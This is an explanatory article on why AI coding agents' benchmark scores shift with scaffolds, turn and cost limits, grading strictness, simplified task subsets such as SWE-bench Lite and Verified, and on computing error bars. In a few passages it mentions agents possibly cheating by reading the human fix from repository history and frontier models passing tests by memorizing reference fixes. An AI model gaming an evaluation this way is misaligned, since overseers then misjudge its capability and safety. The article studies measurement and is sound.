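# Why AI agents' benchmark scores change with grading conditions and simplified task sets

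## How an agent benchmark produces a solve rate

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands, reading the output, and editing files. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Its main result is the solve rate, the percentage of tasks counted as solved. Some papers call it the resolve rate or, where the agent gets one attempt per task, pass@1. Developers report solve rates when they announce new models. The rate depends on the model, the tasks, the software around the model, how much time and money the agent may spend, and the grading, though readers often take it as a measurement of the model alone.

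*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports two solve rates for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 731 public tasks from Scale AI's programming benchmark of that name, 42.7% in one table and 17.6% in another. The lower figure comes from runs capped at 50 turns and $2, while the project page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives a limit of 250 turns and no cost cap for the higher one. The gap of 25 percentage points is as large as many gaps between model generations. Both figures are low by current standards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

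### One task from issue to verdict

SWE-Bench Pro takes its basic design from an older benchmark, *SWE-bench*. To build that benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. After they removed those where the software didn't install or the tests didn't run, 2,294 tasks remained. Each task is to resolve the reported issue, starting from the project's code as it was before the fix.

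One of them, psf\_\_requests-2317, concerns Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user reported that when a program supplies the request method as raw bytes, b'GET', the library converts it to text with the b and the quotation marks still in it. The server does not recognise the result and returns "404 Not Found". The user identified the line responsible, `method = builtin_str(method)`, but was unsure whether the fault was in Requests or in another library that called it. The agent gets this issue text and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It does not get the reference fix (the change a human wrote at the time) or the hidden tests that will later run on its work.

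*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a complete attempt by the model GPT-4 Turbo. The system it describes, also named SWE-agent, is a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context (the text it has in front of it) and controls when it stops. At each turn, the model writes a short comment and one command. The scaffold runs the command in the environment (the files, programs, network access and computing resources the agent works with) and returns the output to the model.

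The attempt took ten commands. The agent searched for the file sessions.py, found two copies, dismissed one as a by-product of building the software and opened the other. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time and the faulty line was further down, so the agent searched for `builtin_str`, found it at line 428 and jumped there. It inserted a check that decodes the method to ordinary text if it arrives as bytes. To test the change, it created a script, added code that sent a b'GET' request to a public test website, and ran it. The site returned 200, the code for success. The agent deleted the script and submitted, and the scaffold saved the change to the repository as a patch of three added lines.

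Grading happens afterwards, without the agent. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, the grader (whatever decides whether a task counts as solved) starts from a clean copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests from the original pull request and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit, the grader tries once to repair its formatting. Then it runs the tests and compares the results with two lists:

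- fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the reference fix and passed after it;
- pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, and which guard against regressions, that is, damage to things that used to work.

The median task has one test on the first list and 51 on the second. A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the grader cannot apply. For the bug in Requests, the project's own test sends a request with the method b"GET", much as the agent's script did. Supermodel Tools' *test\_encoded\_methods()* reproduces that test.

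The agent's patch passed the tests, so it counted as solved. The reference fix instead calls a conversion function that Requests already had, a difference the tests cannot detect. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's version behaves identically but could make the code harder to maintain because it doesn't use the existing function.

The tests can detect a near miss, but a near miss earns no credit. In another task, on the documentation tool Sphinx, Jimenez and colleagues describe a model that edited the correct function but wrote it as if a certain setting were always on. The patch failed a test with the setting off, so it scored zero, the same as an empty submission.

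The solve rate is the percentage of all the tasks in a benchmark that an agent solves. GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent solved 286 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%, a record in the spring of 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of the same tasks, the best score had reached 80.9% by the time OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### The parts of the score

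Almost every step of the Requests attempt could have gone differently with the same model. For example, the agent's trial script needed internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how that research group runs the benchmark in containers without network access, as a precaution against cheating. In that setup, the script would have failed even though the fix was correct, and the agent might have spent its remaining turns trying to repair code that already worked.

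The solve rate depends first on the task set. One agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench but 18.00% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that the benchmark's makers chose for being more self-contained. The solve rate also depends on the instructions, sometimes more heavily. Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues removed these and left only the problem statement, the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grader rejects because they fall outside the narrow set it accepts. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate false negatives from attempts in which the agent built the wrong thing because it had less information.

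A model's settings also affect its score. On the same tasks and under the same limits, GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort and 25.9% at high effort. The company hosting the model can change the result too. When Epoch AI tested open models through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and the test counted failed calls as wrong answers.

Changing the scaffold can affect the solve rate more than changing a setting. On the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line. Scaffolds still matter for today's much stronger models. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. This is why Anthropic, describing its own runs, treats the benchmark as a test of the whole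 agent.

Errors in the environment can raise or lower a score. OpenAI noted in its account of building SWE-bench Verified that a badly installed environment can make tests fail no matter what the agent submits. Leaving a repository's full version history in the environment can raise the score, because the history may contain the human fix, so Epoch AI deletes everything later than the original issue.

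The solve rate also depends on the agent's budget, meaning the turns, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money or time it may use. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when the money ran out, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo ended 1,589 attempts by itself, and 266 of them succeeded (about one in six). The limit cut short another 630 attempts that had some edits in place, and 20 of those succeeded (about one in thirty). Part of this difference arises because harder tasks take longer and would fail more often anyway. Still, a tighter limit can only lower the solve rate, by stopping some attempts that would eventually have succeeded.

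A stricter grader gives a lower score for the same work. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks and found that working code often couldn't be used as it was because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Benchmarks have begun to grade these qualities too. On Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold has a "basic" solve rate of 57.9% and a "tasteful" solve rate of 34.7%.

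The remaining factor is chance. A model normally picks its words with some randomness, and one different command early on can change the rest of the attempt. In six runs of SWE-agent on the Lite tasks, each covering the whole set, the average solve rate changed only a little, but whether the agent solved a given task varied considerably more.

### Chance, conditions and rankings

It helps to write an observed score as *S* = *s*(*c*) + *e*. Here *s*(*c*) is the score the agent would average over endless repetitions under conditions *c*, and *e* is the chance error of the particular evaluation. The difference between two published scores then has two parts:

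*S*₁ − *S*₂ = [*s*(*c*₁) − *s*(*c*₂)] + [*e*₁ − *e*₂]

Repetition shrinks the second bracket. It does nothing to the first. If one laboratory gives its agent 50 turns and another gives it 250, a hundred runs each will produce two very precise numbers that still do not measure the same thing. (More runs average out the luck of individual attempts; luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain shrinks only with more tasks.)

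The SWE-Bench Pro scores include both kinds of gap. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%, with a margin of 3.59 points. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%, a lead of about seven tasks out of 731 that chance could easily produce. The gap between 42.7% and 17.6% is seven times the margin and comes from the difference in conditions.

On a small benchmark, the effect of a change in prompt or settings is easy to confuse with random variation. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with nothing changed varied over a similar range, so a prompt tried only once could have looked best by chance, and the experiment gave no good reason to prefer any of the prompts.

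A difference in conditions may move the level of the scores, the ranking of the models, or both. Removing the extra instructions from SWE-Bench Pro cost GPT-5 about two thirds of its score, and it cost Claude Opus 4.1 nearly as much, from 22.7% to 8.2%. GPT-5 stayed ahead, if only by 0.2 points. The limits on turns and cost had a different effect:

| Model | 50 turns, $2 cap | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
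| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

GPT-5 leads by 8.3 points with tight limits, but Claude Sonnet 4 leads by 0.9 points with looser ones. The second lead is well inside the margin of error, so these figures support only the conclusion that GPT-5's clear advantage disappeared. The reversal may still be real, since Scale AI's project page lists Claude Sonnet 4 at the same 42.7% and GPT-5 at only 36.3%, though it labels these numbers as initial runs.

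Which of the two matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between models mostly needs the ranking, and can get a reasonable one by holding everything else fixed. SWE-bench keeps a separate leaderboard for this purpose, where every model works in the same minimal scaffold. But a fixed condition can suit one model better than another, as the limits on SWE-Bench Pro show.

Safety decisions depend more on the level of a model's score than on its rank. OpenAI states that results of this kind inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. A developer who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous amount of work unaided learns little from the fact that it ranks third. If the evaluation gave the agent too few turns, the developer may see a solve rate of 17.6% where more generous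 limits would have shown 42.7%, and underestimate the model. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, having estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, it wrote that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

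## SWE-bench and its simplified versions, 2023 to 2024

SWE-bench came out in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks. By August 2024 it had two smaller official versions, Lite and Verified, and the same agent could score twice as high on Verified as on the full set. Part of that difference came from removing broken tasks and part from removing difficult ones.

### The full set and its first scores

SWE-bench draws its tasks very unevenly from 12 Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the tasks (37%), while Flask, a smaller framework, supplies 11. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, but the median reference fix edits about 15 lines in a single function.

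Finding those lines was a large part of the difficulty for the first models. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model one prompt containing the issue and some of the repository's files. The model then wrote a patch without searching the code or running anything, so it was not an agent in the present sense. In the main setup, a search program chose the files using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Claude 2, the best of the original models, solved 1.96% of the tasks (45) in this setup. With "oracle" retrieval, which supplied exactly the files that the reference fix had changed, it solved 4.80% (110). When the researchers also hid all code more than 15 lines from the edited lines, it solved 5.93%.

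Showing the model where to work therefore tripled its score. The low starting score reflects the search program, BM25, as much as Claude 2. With prompts of about 13,000 tokens, the length at which Claude 2 scored highest, BM25 found none of the necessary files in 65% of the tasks. Longer prompts included the right files more often, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22% at 50,000 tokens because the models were poor at picking out the faulty code from the rest.

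Even within this one paper, it is easy to compare scores from different conditions by mistake. Jimenez and colleagues write that hiding the irrelevant code raised GPT-4 from 1.3% to 3.4%. The 1.3% matches their figure for GPT-4 Turbo with BM25. With the "oracle" files in full, GPT-4 scored 1.74%, but that run used only a random quarter of the tasks to save money.

Agents that searched the repository themselves, such as SWE-agent, soon replaced both setups. By 5 August 2024, the best score on the full set was 20%.

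### What Lite left out

A full evaluation was expensive, and a score of 2% gave developers little to work with. In March 2024 the benchmark's makers released SWE-bench Lite. The page about Lite on the SWE-bench website lists the selection rules. The makers removed tasks if:

- the issue text had fewer than 40 words, or contained images, external links, or references to other issues, pull requests or particular commits;
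- the reference fix changed more than one file, created or deleted a file, or had more than three separate blocks of edits;
- the tests checked the wording of error messages.

They then sampled 300 tasks from the remainder, which covered 11 of the 12 projects.

The last rule makes the benchmark fairer, since no agent can guess the exact wording of a message it has never seen. The rule against changing several files makes it easier. A bug that needs coordinated changes in four files is a perfectly fair task, and a common kind of hard one. The website nevertheless describes Lite as preserving the difficulty range of the full benchmark. OpenAI describes it as a subsample that made the benchmark easier, and the scores support OpenAI. These are the results of Jimenez and colleagues with BM25 retrieval:

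| Model | Full set, 2,294 tasks | Lite, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% |
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.33% |

Every model scored higher on Lite than on the full benchmark, but by very different proportions. Claude 3 Opus's score rose by about a seventh and GPT-4 Turbo's doubled, so no fixed factor converts a Lite score into a full one. The models solved very few Lite tasks, though (13 for Claude 3 Opus, 9 for Claude 2 and 8 for GPT-4 Turbo), so one or two lucky attempts would change these proportions considerably.

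The SWE-bench website advised developers to report Lite scores instead of full ones when computing cost was a concern. By August 2024 the top score on Lite was 43%, more than double the top score on the full set. Different agents may have achieved the two top scores, so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo attempted both sets, and its Lite score was less than 50% higher than its full-set score.

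### How reviewers made Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how much software work its models could do on their own, but found tasks that looked impossible. One comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function accepts an option named `copy` but ignores it. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose while discussing the fix. The issue doesn't mention a warning.

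Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated a related problem and removed tasks whose tests use a function or class that the reference fix introduced, because its name is an arbitrary choice. They found these tasks by looking for two errors that Python typically raises when a name is missing. The scikit-learn task stayed in because leaving a required sentence out of a warning raises neither error.

To find more such cases, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers separately reviewing each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and estimated how long an engineer would need for the fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated it 2 or higher on either measure or reported another major problem.

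The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, OpenAI discarded 68.3%. The filter was strict because one objection out of three was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently rejected one sound task in ten by mistake, the three together would reject 27% of sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

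About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI included as many as possible of the tasks rated as taking more than an hour, then chose the rest of the 500 at random.

Even so, Verified has few hard tasks. The reviewers rated 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, about 377, as taking an hour or more, and only 45 of these are in Verified. The review was meant to filter out unfair tasks, but it also made the set easier, keeping roughly one in eight of the long tasks compared with more than one in three of the shorter ones. This is probably because long tasks tend to have bigger fixes and more tests, which gives reviewers more to object to.

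### Unfair tasks or hard ones

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified in several open-source scaffolds. In the best of them, Agentless, it solved 33.2% of the tasks, about twice the 16% it solved on the full SWE-bench with the same scaffold. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with documented or default settings, so a little of the difference may be due to chance.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and an agent solves 5% of those, while it solves 30% of the sound ones. For 1,000 tasks:

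| | Tasks | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Sound | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the benchmark's makers remove the faulty tasks, the agent's score rises from 20% to 30%, even though the agent has not changed and gets credit for 20 fewer solutions.

In general, let *f* be the share of faulty tasks, *a* the solve rate on them and *b* the solve rate on sound tasks. Then

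full score = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

filtered score = *b*

rise = *f*(*b* − *a*)

The rise is larger for better agents. An agent that solved every sound task but only 5% of the faulty ones would score 62% on the full set and 100% on the filtered set. Faulty tasks therefore lower all scores and make strong agents look more alike than they are.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of *a*, GPT-4o's success rate on the tasks that OpenAI removed. With 68.3% of tasks removed, a full score of 16% and a filtered score of 33.2%, *a* comes to about 8%. This assumes Verified is typical of all the tasks that survived. On that estimate, about a third of GPT-4o's successes on the full set were on tasks that at least one reviewer had rejected. Some of those tasks must therefore have been possible, or had tests that a lucky guess could pass.

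Removing the 400 tasks would raise the score by the same 10 points whether they were faulty or just very difficult. To find out which explanation was right, OpenAI grouped tasks into bands of estimated difficulty and compared solve rates within each band, averaged over all the scaffolds. If a smaller version only has a larger share of easy tasks, the overall score rises but the rate within each band stays the same. If it has fewer impossible tasks, the rates within the bands should rise too. These rates appeared unchanged from the full set to Lite but rose from the full set to Verified, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks.

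A rough calculation supports this. Tasks of under an hour make up 77.8% of the full set and 91% of Verified. This shift would have the greatest effect if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks in the full set. Its 16% overall would then mean 20.6% on the shorter tasks, and it would score 18.7% on a set with 91% of those. It actually scored 33.2%, so the smaller share of long tasks explains less than 3 of the 17 points gained. A further shift within the under-an-hour group, towards fixes of a few minutes, could explain some more, but the rise within the bands suggests that most of the gain came from removing faulty tasks.

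Some of the tasks called "faulty" may be hard without being unfair, because working out what a vague bug report means is part of a developer's job. Reviewers assumed that a task had no such problems when they estimated how long it would take, so their estimates don't capture this difficulty. Some of what OpenAI counts as better measurement could therefore be an easier test, even within one difficulty band.

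### Fifty tasks, and not quite five hundred

Verified Mini reduces the set again, to 50 tasks. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, describes it as a random subset of Verified. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini*, the documentation of an evaluation tool, describes tasks carefully selected to keep the same distribution of difficulty, test pass rates and performance. It lists the storage needed as 5GB, compared with 130GB for all 500 tasks. This figure supports the second account, since a random tenth of the tasks would take about 13GB if each needed the same space. The difference matters because a random sample is fair to every model on average, while a set that matches Verified for one generation of models may not match it for the next.

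Mini is attractive because it costs less to run. On the Princeton leaderboard, one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort in SWE-agent cost $464, before any discount for caching. At that rate, all 500 tasks would cost about $4,600. But Mini has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points and the chance error is large.

That run scored 72%. *SWE-bench Verified* (Vals AI, 2026) reports a similar score of 70.0% for the same model on all 500 tasks in a minimal scaffold. GPT-5's scores were further apart, at 46% on Mini with medium effort and 69.0% in the Vals AI test. The scaffolds and settings also differed between tests, so neither pair of scores can establish how well the 50 tasks represent the 500.

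Scores labeled "Verified" do not all cover the same 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 tasks. It omits the other 23 because their solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's own machines. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks, then fixed the problems with the rest and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out 16 tasks for reasons such as tests that need network access or code that is incompatible with the listed versions of other software.

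The effect of excluding tasks is usually small. When a public result for GPT-5 Mini was recalculated without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. Excluding them could raise an agent's score by at most 3.2 points (16 out of 500), if the agent failed all 16 and solved everything else. Epoch AI considers this very unlikely, because agents had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. If an agent failed only the other five, excluding all 16 would raise its score by one point.

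GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks, which is about 357 solutions. Its score on all 500 would have been 71.5% if it had failed the 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them. Even the lower figure is above the 69.0% that Vals AI measured on all 500, so the missing tasks cannot explain the whole gap between the two published scores. Some of the gap must come from the scaffold, the model's settings or chance.

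### PaperBench without running the code

A benchmark can also be simplified by keeping every task but checking less when grading. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference with code written from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, a weighted list of requirements developed with one of its authors, and the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent meets, averaged over the papers, so partial work earns credit, unlike in SWE-bench.

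Some requirements cover only the code, which must look like a correct implementation of part of the paper. Others are met only if a particular experiment ran, or if its results match the published ones. To check these, the evaluators copy the agent's work to a fresh machine with a graphics processor (GPU) and run it. A grading model, o3-mini, then grades the work against the rubric.

PaperBench Code-Dev skips running the agent's code and grades only the requirements about code. The agent no longer needs a GPU, and the cost of grading falls from about $66 to $10 per paper. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, scored 24.4% on full PaperBench and 43.4% on Code-Dev, both with a scaffold named IterativeAgent, which stops the model from finishing early. With BasicAgent, the plainer scaffold that Starace and colleagues used for their main results, o1 scored only 13.2% on the full benchmark.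 Of the 30-point gap between that score and the 43.4% on Code-Dev, 11 points come from the scaffold.

The remaining 19 points arose because Code-Dev gives no weight to the stages at which plausible code fails to run or produces the wrong numbers, and agents did badly at those stages. Starace and colleagues point out that, in practice, a grader can't fully confirm that code is correct without running it. Unlike the rise between SWE-bench and Verified, this gap did not come from removing broken tasks.

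Code-Dev is also a poor predictor of the full score. For o1 the correlation between the two was 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared). Starace and colleagues fitted the line

PaperBench = 0.45 × Code-Dev + 0.05

which turns 43.4% into 24.5%, almost exactly o1's real average. But a fitted line always passes through the averages of the data behind it, so the agreement is no evidence that the formula would work for another model. They recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

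### Verified in 2026

The low 2024 scores on Verified are long out of date. In the Vals AI results of 1 September 2026, which cover all 500 tasks and use the same scaffold for nearly every model, six models scored above 95%. Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are already near the maximum.

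The longer tasks are not much of an obstacle now either. On the 42 tasks that reviewers rated at one to four hours, GPT-5 solved 26%, Claude Opus 5 solved 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all of them. The DeepSeek model did slightly worse on the shorter tasks, solving 97% of those rated under 15 minutes and 95% of those rated between 15 minutes and an hour.

These scores are higher than they should be if the tests are as flawed as people thought. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were still invalid after the human review. If most of those tasks reject correct solutions, an agent that hasn't memorized the answers should score no higher than about 90% to 95%. Epoch AI may have overestimated the flaws, or some models may pass faulty tests because they have memorized the expected answers. OpenAI found evidence of such memorization in 2026, when every frontier model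 it tested could reproduce reference fixes or exact details of the problem statements for some of the tasks.

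## Error bars for a benchmark score, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, most reports of benchmark results put the highest score in bold and gave no margin of error, so a score on 50 tasks looked as exact as one on 500. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explained how to calculate the margins. The methods were standard in survey research and the social sciences, but few people who ran benchmarks used them.

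### Tasks as a sample

Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks that nobody has collected. The aim is to estimate the solve rate on that whole population. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If every task counts as either solved or not,

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

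where *p* is the solve rate as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If researchers drew new sets of tasks again and again and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true solve rate. For an agent that scores 70%:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
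| 500 | 2.0 points | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57.3% to 82.7% |

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Published margins of error follow different conventions. Scale Labs' margin of 3.59 points for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-Bench Pro is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Epoch AI plots one standard error on either side of the score, so its bars are about half as long and contain the true value only about 68% of the time.

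The formula above applies only to pass-or-fail scores. PaperBench gives partial credit, so its standard error has to be calculated as the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the pass-or-fail formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Whether an error bar should allow for the choice of tasks depends on how the score will be used. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on these particular tasks, from "generalized accuracy", the score on all tasks like them. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it only covers variation between an agent's runs on the same tasks. Among the 22 models NIST tested, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark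 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing an agent for its own code needs generalized accuracy, because it won't be using the agent to fix those 500 old bugs.

### Tasks from the same repository

The simple formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project often aren't, because an agent that handles Django's code well will probably do well on many Django tasks. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, and one from Flask.

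Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. The calculation takes every pair of tasks from the same group and multiplies together their distances from the average score:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in one group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The products are mostly positive, and the error grows, if tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, but they roughly cancel if the tasks are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

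Repositories are much less uniform than reading passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analyzed the public results of 129 agents on Verified and found that, for the median agent, differences between repositories made up only 3.4% of the variation in outcomes. A standard approximation shows why even this small share matters. With *m* tasks from each group and a share *ρ* of the variation lying between groups, clustering multiplies the variance by

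1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For 20 tasks from each of two repositories, this comes to about 1.65, which makes the standard error about 1.3 times as large. Qiu checked this by drawing many such samples from the real results. Their scores had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The 40 tasks from two repositories therefore gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

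The effect on the full set could be larger, because the average task in Verified shares its repository with 128 others. Putting that number into the approximation multiplies the variance by about 5.4 and raises the standard error at a score of 70% from 2.0 to 4.7 points. The larger figure is rough, but it is the relevant one for estimating how an agent would do on unfamiliar projects. For more issues from the same 12 projects, in the same proportions, the standard error is still 2.0 points.

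Twelve repositories are also too few to measure the differences between repositories well. Qiu calculated clustered 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories from the two-repository samples, and these intervals contained the agent's full score only 53% of the time. When Qiu instead took *ρ* from other agents' earlier results and used it to widen the ordinary interval, the figure rose to about 95%.

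*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) instead gives every repository equal weight. The agent TRAE, using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, then scores 78.0% instead of 78.8%, but its interval runs from 69.4% to 84.6%, about twice the ordinary width, because the single Flask task now counts as much as all 231 Django tasks combined.

### More tasks or more attempts

Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

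variance = (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

*B* measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same task, and *K* is the number of attempts per task. More attempts per task reduce only the *W* part, while more tasks reduce both parts.

In Miller's example, the agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes *B* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. The standard errors are then:

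| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | unlimited | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

The second and last rows both use 2,000 attempts, but the error is smaller when they are spread over more tasks. Treating four attempts at each of 500 tasks as 2,000 independent results would understate the error, giving 1.1 points instead of the real 1.6.

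Real agents can gain less from repetition than this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs on Verified, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.1 points. The standard error for a single run at that score is about 2.2 points, and averaging unlimited runs would lower it only to about 1.9.

How much repeated attempts reduce the error also depends on the tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task three times. On 60 Python tasks it scored 36.1%, with a standard error of 6.2 points. It solved 22 of the tasks at least once and 21 of those every time, so the error was the same as for one attempt. On 60 Go tasks, its successes were less consistent, and three attempts reduced the error from about 4.6 points to 3.9.

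Miller advises against reducing *W* by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are again spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. *W* falls to zero, but *B* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

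Some benchmarks calculate their error bars only from repeated runs of the same tasks. Wang (2025) criticizes Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Such bars measure *W* and leave out *B*, so they are too short for any claim about tasks outside the benchmark.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents that attempt the same tasks face the same easy and hard ones, and a paired comparison uses this. Suppose agent A solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and agent B solves 365 (73%), with one attempt each:

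| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 325 | 25 |
| A fails | 40 | 110 |

The unpaired method ignores the overlap and combines the agents' separate standard errors, about 2.0 points each:

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 2.9 points

The paired method scores each task by the difference between the agents. A task counts as +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average is 15/500, or 3 points, and its standard error is

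√((65/500 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 1.6 points

The 435 tasks on which the agents agree contribute very little to this error. The 95% interval for B's lead is −2.6 to 8.6 points without pairing and −0.1 to 6.1 with it. If the agents were equally good, a lead this large in either direction would occur by chance about 29% of the time without pairing and 6% with it. Both are above the usual 5% threshold, but this does not show that the agents are equal, because the paired interval includes a lead of 6 points.

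The result is close, though. Under the rule for paired results in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the gap in tasks must be at least 1.96 times the square root of the number of tasks on which the agents disagree. Here that is 1.96 × √65, or 15.8 tasks, and B leads by 15. A split of 41 to 24 would have met this threshold.

Leading agents disagree about as often as the two in this example. Liu and colleagues compared neighbors among the top 30 entries on the public Verified leaderboard, using an exact form of the paired test. The median pair disagreed on 61 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task, and none of the 29 gaps between neighbors was significant. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 gaps were significant.

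Scores near 100% leave even less room for one agent to lead another. In the exact test, a lead on 500 tasks must be at least six tasks to reach the 5% threshold, even if the weaker agent solved nothing that the stronger one missed. In the Vals AI results, Claude Opus 5 is only three tasks ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, so one run of each can't establish which is better.

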